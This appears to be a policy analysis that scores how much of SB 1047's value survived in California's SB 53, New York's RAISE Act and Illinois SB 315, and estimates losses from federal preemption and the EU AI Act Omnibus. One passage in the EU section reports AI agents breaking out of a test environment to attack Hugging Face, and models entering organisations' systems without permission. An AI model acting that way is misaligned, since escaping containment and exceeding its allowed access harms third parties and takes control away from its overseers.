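The table does not show some of the biggest changes, which are in the definitions. Under the August text, a developer would have had to report stolen model weights if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 counts a theft as an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A report made after that harm has occurred can do little to prevent it, whether the deadline is three days or fifteen.

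The vetoed bill allowed larger penalties than SB 53, but the large ones would have applied only after harm or an imminent threat. For a model trained on $1 billion of compute, the first penalty could have reached $100 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to all its duties. A developer that never publishes a safety plan can be fined under SB 53, but under the vetoed bill it might have faced a court order and no civil penalty.

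SB 53 also contains provisions that SB 1047 lacked. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. Its whistleblower protections cover fewer people than SB 1047's would have, but they are stronger in court. Once whistleblowers show that their disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove it would have acted the same way anyway.

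### How much survived in SB 53?

The next table turns these comparisons into scores. The balanced weights spread the benefit widely across the rows. The deterrence weights reflect the view that companies respond mainly to the threat of being sued. All the numbers are judgements. Thresholds have no row because they decide who must comply, so they multiply the total score. All three texts cover the leading developers, so that multiplier is close to 1.

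| Provision | Balanced weight | Deterrence weight | February 2024 | August 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | 25 | 15 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Audits | 15 | 10 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Incident reports | 15 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Shutdown capability | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Duty of care and liability | 20 | 35 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Penalties | 10 | 15 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Whistleblowers | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
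| **Total, balanced weights** | | | 79.5 | 88.5 | 34.5 |
| **Total, deterrence weights** | | | 87.5 | 82.5 | 25.5 |

Whether amendment weakened SB 1047 depends on which weights are used. With the balanced weights, the August bill was worth 111 per cent of the first draft, because the new audits and wider whistleblower protection outweighed the weaker liability provisions. With the deterrence weights, it was worth 94 per cent.

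SB 53 kept 39 per cent of the vetoed bill's value with the balanced weights and 31 per cent with the deterrence weights. The score for the safety plan is the least certain, because nobody yet knows whether companies will write demanding plans when they choose most of the content. Moving that score up or down by 0.2 widens the range to 27–45 per cent, which gives a dilution index of 55–73 per cent.

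Adding up the rows assumes that each provision works alone, which isn't quite true. An audit is worth more when it checks a company against a duty of care than when it checks the company against its own plan. Penalties also support every other provision, so an evaluator should count compliance lost to small fines either here or in the share enforced, but not both.

### Where the audit duty went

Stricter proposals in the session that produced California's SB 53 would have required a "kill switch" and outside audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law and the first to require a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois law, SB 315, otherwise follows the California and New York template closely.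 Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reporting by companies to outside verification.

The Illinois audits start on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). SB 1047's audits would have started two years earlier. The Illinois audits are also narrower. According to the law firm Akerman, they check whether developers follow their own policies and procedures, whereas SB 1047's auditors would have checked compliance with a duty to take reasonable care. A score of 0.6 on the audit row seems fair.

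Illinois matters to a valuation of California's bill because the same few companies do business in both states. If the Illinois audits work, the combined share of SB 1047's value rises from 39 to 47 per cent with the balanced weights, starting in 2028. An evaluator should credit that gain to the Illinois campaign and not also to SB 53.

In California's 2025–2026 session, AB 1405 as introduced would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. Neither draft required frontier developers to be audited. Rules for auditors could improve audits that another law requires, but on their own they leave the audit row close to SB 53's 0.1. The New York and Illinois laws do not restore the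 shutdown duty either.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York shows how a governor can weaken a bill without vetoing it. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators amend it the following year, a common arrangement in New York known as a chapter amendment. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. For three months, the signed law contained duties and penalties that she and the legislature had already agreed to remove.

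The amendment on the New York State Senate website repeals the entire original article and puts a new one in its place.

| Provision | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Required, with a yearly review | Required, largely in California's form |
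| Dangerous models | No release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, with California's narrower definition |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general | New office in the financial regulator, able to write rules |

Negotiators removed the RAISE Act's ban on releasing dangerous models, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and the new article of the law has no section devoted to one. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) describes the ban, and Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) gives the original spending threshold.

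JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* pointed out that the text Hochul signed still allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, although her office had announced $1 million and $3 million. BillTrack50's summary of the amending bill gives the lower pair, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a cap of $1 million per violation. These two accounts differ only for repeat offenders, and both imply a cut of at least 90 per cent.

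Suppose the safety plan and the ban each provided 30 per cent of the June text's value, and incident reports and penalties 20 per cent each. If the final law scores 0.7 on the plan, 0 on the ban, 0.5 on incident reports and 0.1 on penalties, it keeps 33 per cent of that value. The new office could recover some of the rest because, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it can write rules without waiting for the legislature. If the office adds 10 points, the share rises to 43 per cent. The later start date, January 2027, should be counted in the timing of the benefits, not in these scores.

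The size of the loss also depends on which draft is the baseline. The March 2025 draft protected employees who raise concerns, but the June version did not. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that earlier drafts also included outside audits. The loss is larger when measured from March than from June, though it is hard to know whether those provisions could have passed.

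### What was the veto worth?

The veto of SB 1047 was a partial loss, because SB 53 later replaced about a third of the bill. The two-rate model can estimate the size of the loss. One unit is one year of the vetoed bill at full strength, and the count covers ten years from January 2025, when the bill would have taken effect. With a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, signing it would have yielded about 6.3 units. SB 53 took effect a year later and is worth 0.39 units a year on the balanced weights, so it yields about 2.3 units at the same hazard rate. The net loss from the veto was therefore about 4 units, with SB 53 recovering 37 per cent of the original 6.3.

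This slightly overstates the loss, because SB 1047's audits and its largest penalties would not have begun until January 2026 anyway. Whether the stronger law would have lasted as long matters more. If SB 1047's hazard rate had been 20 per cent a year and SB 53's is 5 per cent, SB 1047 would have yielded 4.3 units in total and SB 53 yields 2.8, or 65 per cent as much. Federal threats to state AI laws could raise both rates.

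How much credit the failed campaign for SB 1047 deserves depends on whether SB 53 would have existed without SB 1047. Much of the evidence suggests that SB 53 grew directly out of the earlier bill. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both, and both would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. The California Legislature's Senate analysis *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists SB 53's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047.

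The governor's experts are the other link. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he would work with leading academics, and their California Report on Frontier AI Policy appeared in June 2025. SB 53's findings credit the group with "sound principles" and cite the report as evidence of advancing capabilities. Newsom could more easily sign a bill that followed his experts' advice. But the report doesn't fully explain SB 53's content, because it also favoured independent assessment of developers' claims, and the law only requires companies to describe how they use such assessments.

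A similar law might also have come without the failed campaign. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so requiring them was a fairly small step, and New York legislators were working on their own bill. If California would otherwise have passed an equivalent of SB 53 three years later than it did, the campaign added about half a unit. It added nothing if the law would have passed on the same day regardless, and all 2.3 units if it would never have passed. Wiener called the veto a setback but argued that the debate had advanced AI safety internationally, an effect this calculation leaves out.

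Critics of SB 1047 would say the veto was a gain. Newsom argued that a rule based on the size of models could give the public false confidence while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who later helped to lead his expert group, warned that the bill would hurt open-source developers and academic research. SB 53 does little to address Newsom's objection, since it uses the same 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test that exempts even more companies from most duties. It does more to address Li's concern, because it removed the duty of care and the damages that developers of open models feared most.

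Even if the duty of care and liability did as much harm as the good credited to them under the balanced weights, the vetoed bill would still be worth about twice as much as SB 53. The two bills would be equal in value only if that harm were three and a half times as large. Someone who thinks the veto was right must therefore believe that liability would have been very damaging, or that audits, shutdown capability and fast incident reports are worth much less than their weights. The second belief is reasonable, since there is little evidence on what any of these provisions achieve.

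### When is dilution a fair price?

A weaker text is worth accepting if its value exceeds what advocates could expect from holding out. SB 53 was worth about 39 per cent as much as the vetoed bill. If refusing it meant getting either the strong bill or nothing, holding out made sense only if the strong bill had more than a 39 per cent chance of becoming law. If there was also an even chance of getting the weak version a year later, that threshold would fall to about 26 per cent, because advocates would lose less by refusing.

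California's chance of getting the strong bill was almost certainly below either figure. Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records that SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Overriding the veto would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill received. Holding out would have meant waiting for the next governor, who takes office in January 2027. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, the weaker bill passed the Assembly by 59 to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8. The concessions made little difference in the Senate, where the original already had enough support, and mainly secured the governor's signature.

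Some cuts weaken a bill more than their weight suggests. Narrowing the definition of an incident leaves the reporting duty in place but removes many of the reports, and a penalty that is too small weakens every duty it enforces. Advocates who can save only a few provisions should protect definitions, coverage and penalties before adding more duties, even though duties attract more press attention.

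It remains unclear whether a modest law leads to stronger ones. Akerman argues that SB 315's narrow scope is a strength, and Illinois did add an audit duty to a template that California had weakened. But MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as the basis of a de facto national standard, and a company that supports a weak standard may do so partly because it expects the standard to stay weak. Freitas-Groff's finding that interest fades after a vote is another reason to doubt that stronger laws will follow. An evaluator who expects a diluted law to be strengthened should estimate that probability separately, and should not raise the scores of the text in force today.

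## How much should US state AI laws be discounted for federal preemption?

California's SB 53 could lose most of its force to federal preemption even if California never amends it. Between July 2025 and November 2026, Congress and the Trump administration proposed or attempted preemption in at least seven ways. As of early December 2026, no federal statute or court ruling had displaced a state AI law.

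### What preemption can and can't do

Preemption is express when Congress writes into a statute that certain state laws no longer apply. It is implied when the statute doesn't mention state law, but a judge finds that a state law conflicts with it or that Congress has left the states no room to regulate the subject.

How much power a state loses depends on whether Congress sets a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling bars stricter state rules, as when federal law stops states from adding their own requirements for how slaughterhouses handle meat. A floor bars only weaker rules, so California can set a minimum wage far above the federal $7.25 an hour.

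The Constitution, federal statutes and treaties take precedence over state law. An executive order doesn't, because it only instructs the president's own officials, so it can't void a state law by itself. A president can tell federal lawyers to sue a state, ask agencies to use powers Congress has given them, or withhold money where Congress allows it. A state can challenge any of these actions in court, and its law stays valid unless a judge rules otherwise.

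### The attempts so far

The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate stripped from the budget bill in July 2025 would not have created any federal AI duties to replace those laws. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes it as an effort led by Senator Ted Cruz. That November, Trump and House majority leader Steve Scalise wanted to add a ban on state AI rules to the annual defence bill, which many lawmakers regard as must-pass (Common Dreams, *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban*, 2025). That attempt also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

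Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order set up the Justice Department's task force, told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws, and threatened the states on that list with the loss of some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) puts the whole broadband programme at $42.5 billion, but the threat covers only funds not needed for building networks. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue. Even if the threat holds up in court, a listed state's law remains valid, though keeping it would cost the state more.

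In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", as Broadband Breakfast reported. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement gives an agency's reading of the law, and judges can disagree with it. Trump's order had asked the commission to address state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so this argument for preemption fits it poorly.

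In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework asking it to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens". The framework would have left states their general laws on children and consumers, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. The White House also opposed creating a new federal AI regulator, so a law built on the framework would probably put little in SB 53's place.

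The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would have frozen state laws on how companies develop AI models. In return, it would have required the largest developers to hire outside auditors every six months. Both provisions would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI also refused to treat the draft as a basis for discussion, according to Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

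The two sponsors then moved the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. Its preemption clause, Section 9(b), is narrower than the draft's, covering only transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting, but it has no end date. On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a new version that turns the clause into a floor that states could exceed. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

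Over these seventeen months the proposed terms moved in the states' favour, from a ten-year freeze with nothing in return to new federal duties that would serve as a floor. The elections should move them further in that direction. From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, which is short of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a Trump veto. A floor would therefore need some Republican senators and probably Trump's signature. A ceiling would need Democratic votes, so House Republicans' best chance of passing one on their own terms is the year-end package that includes the testing centre's statute, though that would also need Democratic votes in the Senate.

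### Colorado changed its law before any court ruled

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies that build or use high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite stating reservations, and urged legislators to revise it. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026, before the act had taken effect, Polis signed a notice-based replacement.

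The original duties in Colorado's AI act never applied, so a survival curve that starts at signing would count the act as surviving for two years, though it produced no benefit in that time. Federal pressure was not the only cause. Governor Polis had doubts from the start, and legislators delayed the act four months before Trump's order.

Other states resisted similar pressure. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, asked him to veto it. New York completed its RAISE Act and Illinois passed its audit law after Trump signed his order. Outside pressure seems to work best on states whose own leaders already want to retreat, but there are too few cases to support a stronger conclusion.

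Colorado's legislature made the change, so an evaluator can count this risk in the yearly rate for repeal or weakening by the state legislature. It shouldn't be counted again under preemption.

### One national standard or fifty

Companies that want preemption argue that differing state rules are costly to follow and slow the spread of AI. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, and 131 became law. It estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on CCIA's assumptions.

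Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gave a more concrete example at a panel on 1 December, saying that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do it. He also argued that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Neither argument has much force against SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws largely follow California's, so a developer that complies in one state has done most of what the others require, and most of the duties don't apply to small businesses. The industry's case would be stronger if the three laws diverged, as they have begun to do with the Illinois audits.

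The states reply that they acted because Congress did not. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court (Broadband Breakfast). Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he thought the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the main subject of SB 53. The states' case is therefore stronger for laws on deepfakes, fraud or children than for frontier safety laws, if Congress regulates frontier developers.

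### What would replace SB 53?

The net loss from a ceiling depends on the federal duties that come with it. The table scores the FRONTIER Act as introduced (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), using the balanced weights from the comparison of SB 1047 and SB 53. The new scores, like those in that comparison, are judgements.

| Provision | Weight | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Main reason for the federal score |
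|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | 25 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Plans must meet federal minimum requirements |
| Audits | 15 | 0.1 | 1 | Yearly audits, plus outside reviews at least every six months for the largest developers |
| Incident reports | 15 | 0.4 | 1 | 72 hours, and stolen model weights count even if nobody is hurt |
| Shutdown capability | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | The commerce secretary could suspend a model in an emergency |
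| Duty of care and liability | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Only a ban on misleading statements |
| Penalties | 10 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues |
| Whistleblowers | 10 | 0.7 | 0 | No protection |
| **Total** | | **34.5** | **61** | |

Section 9(b) does not cover whistleblowers, so SB 53's whistleblower provisions, worth 7 of the law's 34.5 points, would probably survive. The other 27.5 points, or 80 per cent, are exposed to preemption, and the federal duties that would replace them are worth 61 points on paper. A ceiling of this kind would therefore leave Californians better protected unless federal enforcement were less than about 45 per cent as effective as California's would have been. The deterrence weights give nearly the same threshold, 44 per cent.

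California could limit the damage from lax federal enforcement, because the bill lets state attorneys general who opt in sue developers for breaking the federal rules. However, a state can't sue over violations already covered by a federal suit, and it must pause its own case if the federal suit comes later. A hostile administration could use these limits to take over a case and settle it on lenient terms.

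The 45 per cent threshold also assumes that California would never have strengthened SB 53. If the state would have doubled the value of the exposed duties, perhaps by copying the Illinois audits, the threshold rises to 90 per cent. Some supporters of state laws oppose a federal ceiling even when the federal duties are stronger than the states' current ones. They are making a reasonable bet that the states would have gone further.

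Section 9(b) bars "new substantive obligations" without defining "new", which could change the result for SB 53. If "new" means adopted after the act passes, the clause blocks only later state rules and SB 53 stays in force. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53 as one of the clause's targets.

The bill would preempt state laws at once but give developers a year to publish their safety plans and hire auditors. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress not to preempt state laws until the federal replacements were ready, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The gap could remove as much as 80 per cent of SB 53 for one year, or up to 8 per cent of its value over ten years. The actual loss would be smaller, because developers would have to publish reports on new models from the start.

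### A probability tree for SB 53

The branches of the tree multiply:

> Expected loss = chance that Congress acts × chance of a ceiling × share of the law displaced × share of years affected × (1 − value of the federal duties relative to the state duties they replace)

The table gives two sets of inputs for the ten years from January 2027. All the probabilities are assumptions. In the high-loss set, Congress passes a permanent ceiling close to what the White House asked for, with light federal duties. In the low-loss set, any ceiling lasts three years and comes with the FRONTIER Act's duties, which federal officials enforce half as well as California would have enforced SB 53.

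| Step | High-loss set | Low-loss set |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes a law that preempts frontier AI rules | 40% | 20% |
| The law is a ceiling | 75% | 25% |
| Share of SB 53's value displaced | 80% | 80% |
| Share of the ten years affected | 90% | 30% |
| Value of federal duties relative to those displaced | 25% | 110% |
| **Expected change in protection** | **−16%** | **about 0** |

The high-loss figure is an average over a 30 per cent chance that a federal ceiling removes 54 per cent of SB 53's value and a 70 per cent chance that Congress causes no loss. Someone relying on SB 53 as a backup for other safeguards should plan for the 54 per cent loss.

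The federal duties matter more than anything else in the high-loss column. With no federal duties, as in the 2025 moratorium, the loss rises from 16 to 22 per cent. With the FRONTIER Act's duties at half enforcement, it becomes a gain of 2 per cent. Limiting the ceiling to three years would cut the loss to 5 per cent, and giving the narrow reading of "new" a 30 per cent chance would cut it to 11 per cent. But a three-year ceiling is much less reassuring if the law matters most in those years.

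The first two inputs aren't independent. The industry wants a federal law mainly to escape stricter state rules, which a floor would still allow, and most Democrats oppose a ceiling. Either version would lose some of the votes it needs, which is a reason to keep the chance that Congress acts well below half. Delay could raise or lower that chance. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, argued in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that preemption gets harder as states pass more laws. But more state laws also give companies more reason to compromise.

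These results should replace the 3 per cent yearly preemption rate in the earlier ten-year example, rather than be added to it, because that rate assumed preemption would end the whole law. Court challenges still need a separate rate.

A federal floor is treated as no loss in the tree because stricter state rules would stand and weaker ones would give way to stronger federal duties. The public loses no protection if federal enforcement is adequate, but SB 53 can still lose credit. Once federal law requires as much as SB 53 does, the state law adds little beyond its whistleblower protections, even if all of it remains law. Some of the federal duties may exist because of the state laws, since lawyers at DLA Piper, cited by Hendrix, thought the June draft drew on those laws. Any duties that would have been enacted without SB 53 reduce its counterfactual value, whether federal law sets a floor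 or a ceiling.

The estimate needs a separate branch for losses like Colorado's, where a state weakens its own law under pressure. A 10 per cent chance that California halves the value of SB 53 in response to lawsuits or funding threats would lower the law's expected value by another 5 per cent. Under the low-loss assumptions, that is far more than the expected loss from Congress, so an evaluator who accepts them should spend more time studying California's next governor and legislature than votes in Congress.

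## What did the EU AI Act lose to delay and simplification?

No higher government can override the EU's AI Act, but the legislators who passed it amended it within two years. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties on high-risk systems, narrowed several other duties and banned two kinds of AI system. It left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. These changes need separate estimates because someone worried about biased hiring software lost far more than someone worried about losing control of advanced models.

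### The calendar before and after

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were due to start in stages over the following three years.

| Duty | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| First set of banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
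| Telling users about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| National sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
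| Bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

The European Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Mondaq (2026) reported that negotiators expected a deal in April 2026 but disagreed over the list of regulated products. They reached one on 7 May. The new law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

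For eight months, companies had to decide whether to prepare for August 2026 or bet on a postponement. Those that prepared spent money earlier than they had to, while those that waited lost nothing. This may make companies more likely to wait when the next deadline approaches.

### What legislators narrowed

The original Act required every company that builds or uses AI to ensure that its staff understood the technology well enough. Companies must now only "take measures to support" that understanding, and are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level. The Commission had wanted to leave the task to itself and national governments, so the final version keeps part of the companies' original duty.

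Legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. This probably weakens protection only a little, because the exception still covers the dangerous cases.

The loss is less certain for machinery. The Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to it directly, but the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2028. The public loses nothing if the Commission does this well and on time, but officials could delay or dilute this extra step. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 which of the Act's duties to limit for other products covered by safety laws that already offer equal protection.

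A smaller change may matter more to outside watchdogs. A company can claim that its system is harmless despite falling under a listed high-risk use, but it must register the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed scrapping this requirement. Legislators kept it, but companies no longer have to summarise their grounds for the claim in the database. Regulators can still ask for the full assessment, but journalists and campaigners will see only which exemption the company relied on.

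Firms slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized under the EU's definition also gained the simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines that the original Act had reserved for smaller companies.

### What legislators added

Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems meant to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans also cover general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company has not built in reasonable safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

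The Commission's proposal contained neither ban. Both are new wins for the advocates who sought them, though some of the conduct was already a crime under other laws. The Omnibus should therefore be credited with the extra protection that comes from holding the toolmaker responsible as well as the person who misuses the tool.

Legislators also strengthened the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. It now has sole charge of most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can inspect offices, make a company's promises binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. An expert quoted by Euronews (2025) had feared that enforcement would vary between countries, as it has with data protection. Having a single enforcer reduces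 that risk for these systems.

The new text provides for "adequate resources" for the office but leaves the amount to the annual budget. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff as its new powers began.

### The reasons and the reply

Legislators gave two practical reasons for the postponement. Technical standards, which turn the Act's broad requirements into steps an engineer can follow, had missed their April 2025 deadline, and many governments had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected and put effective application at risk. The preamble also cites competitiveness and innovation as reasons to reduce the burden on companies that face several sets of product rules.

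Critics disputed that the law left protection intact. In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations called the Commission's wider package of digital reforms the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. The EU's data protection authorities supported some simplification, but in January 2026 they raised concerns about postponing the core high-risk rules while the technology was changing quickly. The authorities also wanted companies to keep registering systems that the companies claimed were exempt.

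The critics are right that people have less protection during the delay. The preamble says the changes do not reduce the level of protection, but a person rejected by hiring software in early 2027 has fewer rights than they would have had under the original timetable. Standards were also never compulsory. Regulators presume that a company following them complies, but companies could have complied by other means.

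The practical case for delay is reasonable. Without standards or working authorities, many companies would have guessed how to comply and few would have been checked. An evaluator therefore has to estimate how much protection the duties would have provided in those 16 months.

The Commission first proposed to start the duties once it had confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Legislators instead made those the fixed start dates, which gave companies certainty but took away the public's chance of an earlier start.

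### The withdrawn liability directive

The EU also dropped the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. It would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company had broken a relevant duty, judges could also have presumed that the breach caused what the AI did, unless the company proved otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year.

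The directive was never a policy win, because neither Parliament nor the Council had adopted it. The loss is the directive's value multiplied by the chance that it would have passed. An evaluator who valued it at 10 units and gave it a 30 per cent chance of passing should record a loss of 3 units.

Two things reduce that figure further. First, a revised Product Liability Directive, which governments must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software and makes it easier to claim for injury, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover discrimination, so the rejected job applicant is still worse off. Second, the withdrawn directive would have relied partly on breaches of the AI Act's high-risk duties, and companies can't breach those duties before they apply. Adding the full value lost to the delay and to the withdrawal would therefore count some of the same protection twice.

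### The rules that kept their dates

Neither practical reason for delay applied to the rules for general-purpose models. Developers already had a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show them how to comply, and the Commission enforces the rules itself instead of relying on 27 national governments.

All developers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Legislators did remove the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, arguing that the codes have limited legal effect.

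No one could enforce these duties in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

The AI Office used the first of these powers within weeks. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates the first requests for information to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives 24 August. One set of requests covered safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

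The second set is useful evidence about duties that no one enforces. A year after the rule began, dozens of developers had apparently not met one of its simpler requirements. Some may not have broken the law, because models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Lawyers disagree a little about how binding the requests are. Mätzler notes that the office titled them "Simple request for information". Under the new rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, although the office can fine it for a misleading answer. But these requests are probably binding despite the title, because requests to model developers are made under an older article of the Act, and the Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply.

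The requests followed two months of incidents. In July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems without permission. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the Commission was in close contact with both companies. By mid-September the Commission was also building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

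On 11 October the news site Arab48 (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies, some of them from Chinese companies. A request can lead to a formal investigation, but it is not a finding that a company broke the law. The Commission's next visible step came on 2 December, as the ban on intimate imagery began. It used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps. Its guidelines on the ban were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

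Four months is too short to judge enforcement. The Commission has used its power to ask questions, which is easy. The harder test will be whether it orders a developer to change a model it wants to sell.

### What is a 16-month delay worth?

If the duties on listed high-risk uses would have produced the same benefit every month for ten years from August 2026, a 16-month delay removes 16 of 120 months, or 13 per cent of the benefit. For regulated products, the 12-month delay removes 10 per cent.

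The loss is larger if the Act may not last the decade, because the delay removes the earliest months, when the Act is most likely to be in force. With an invented hazard rate of 5 per cent a year, the loss rises from 13 to 16 per cent.

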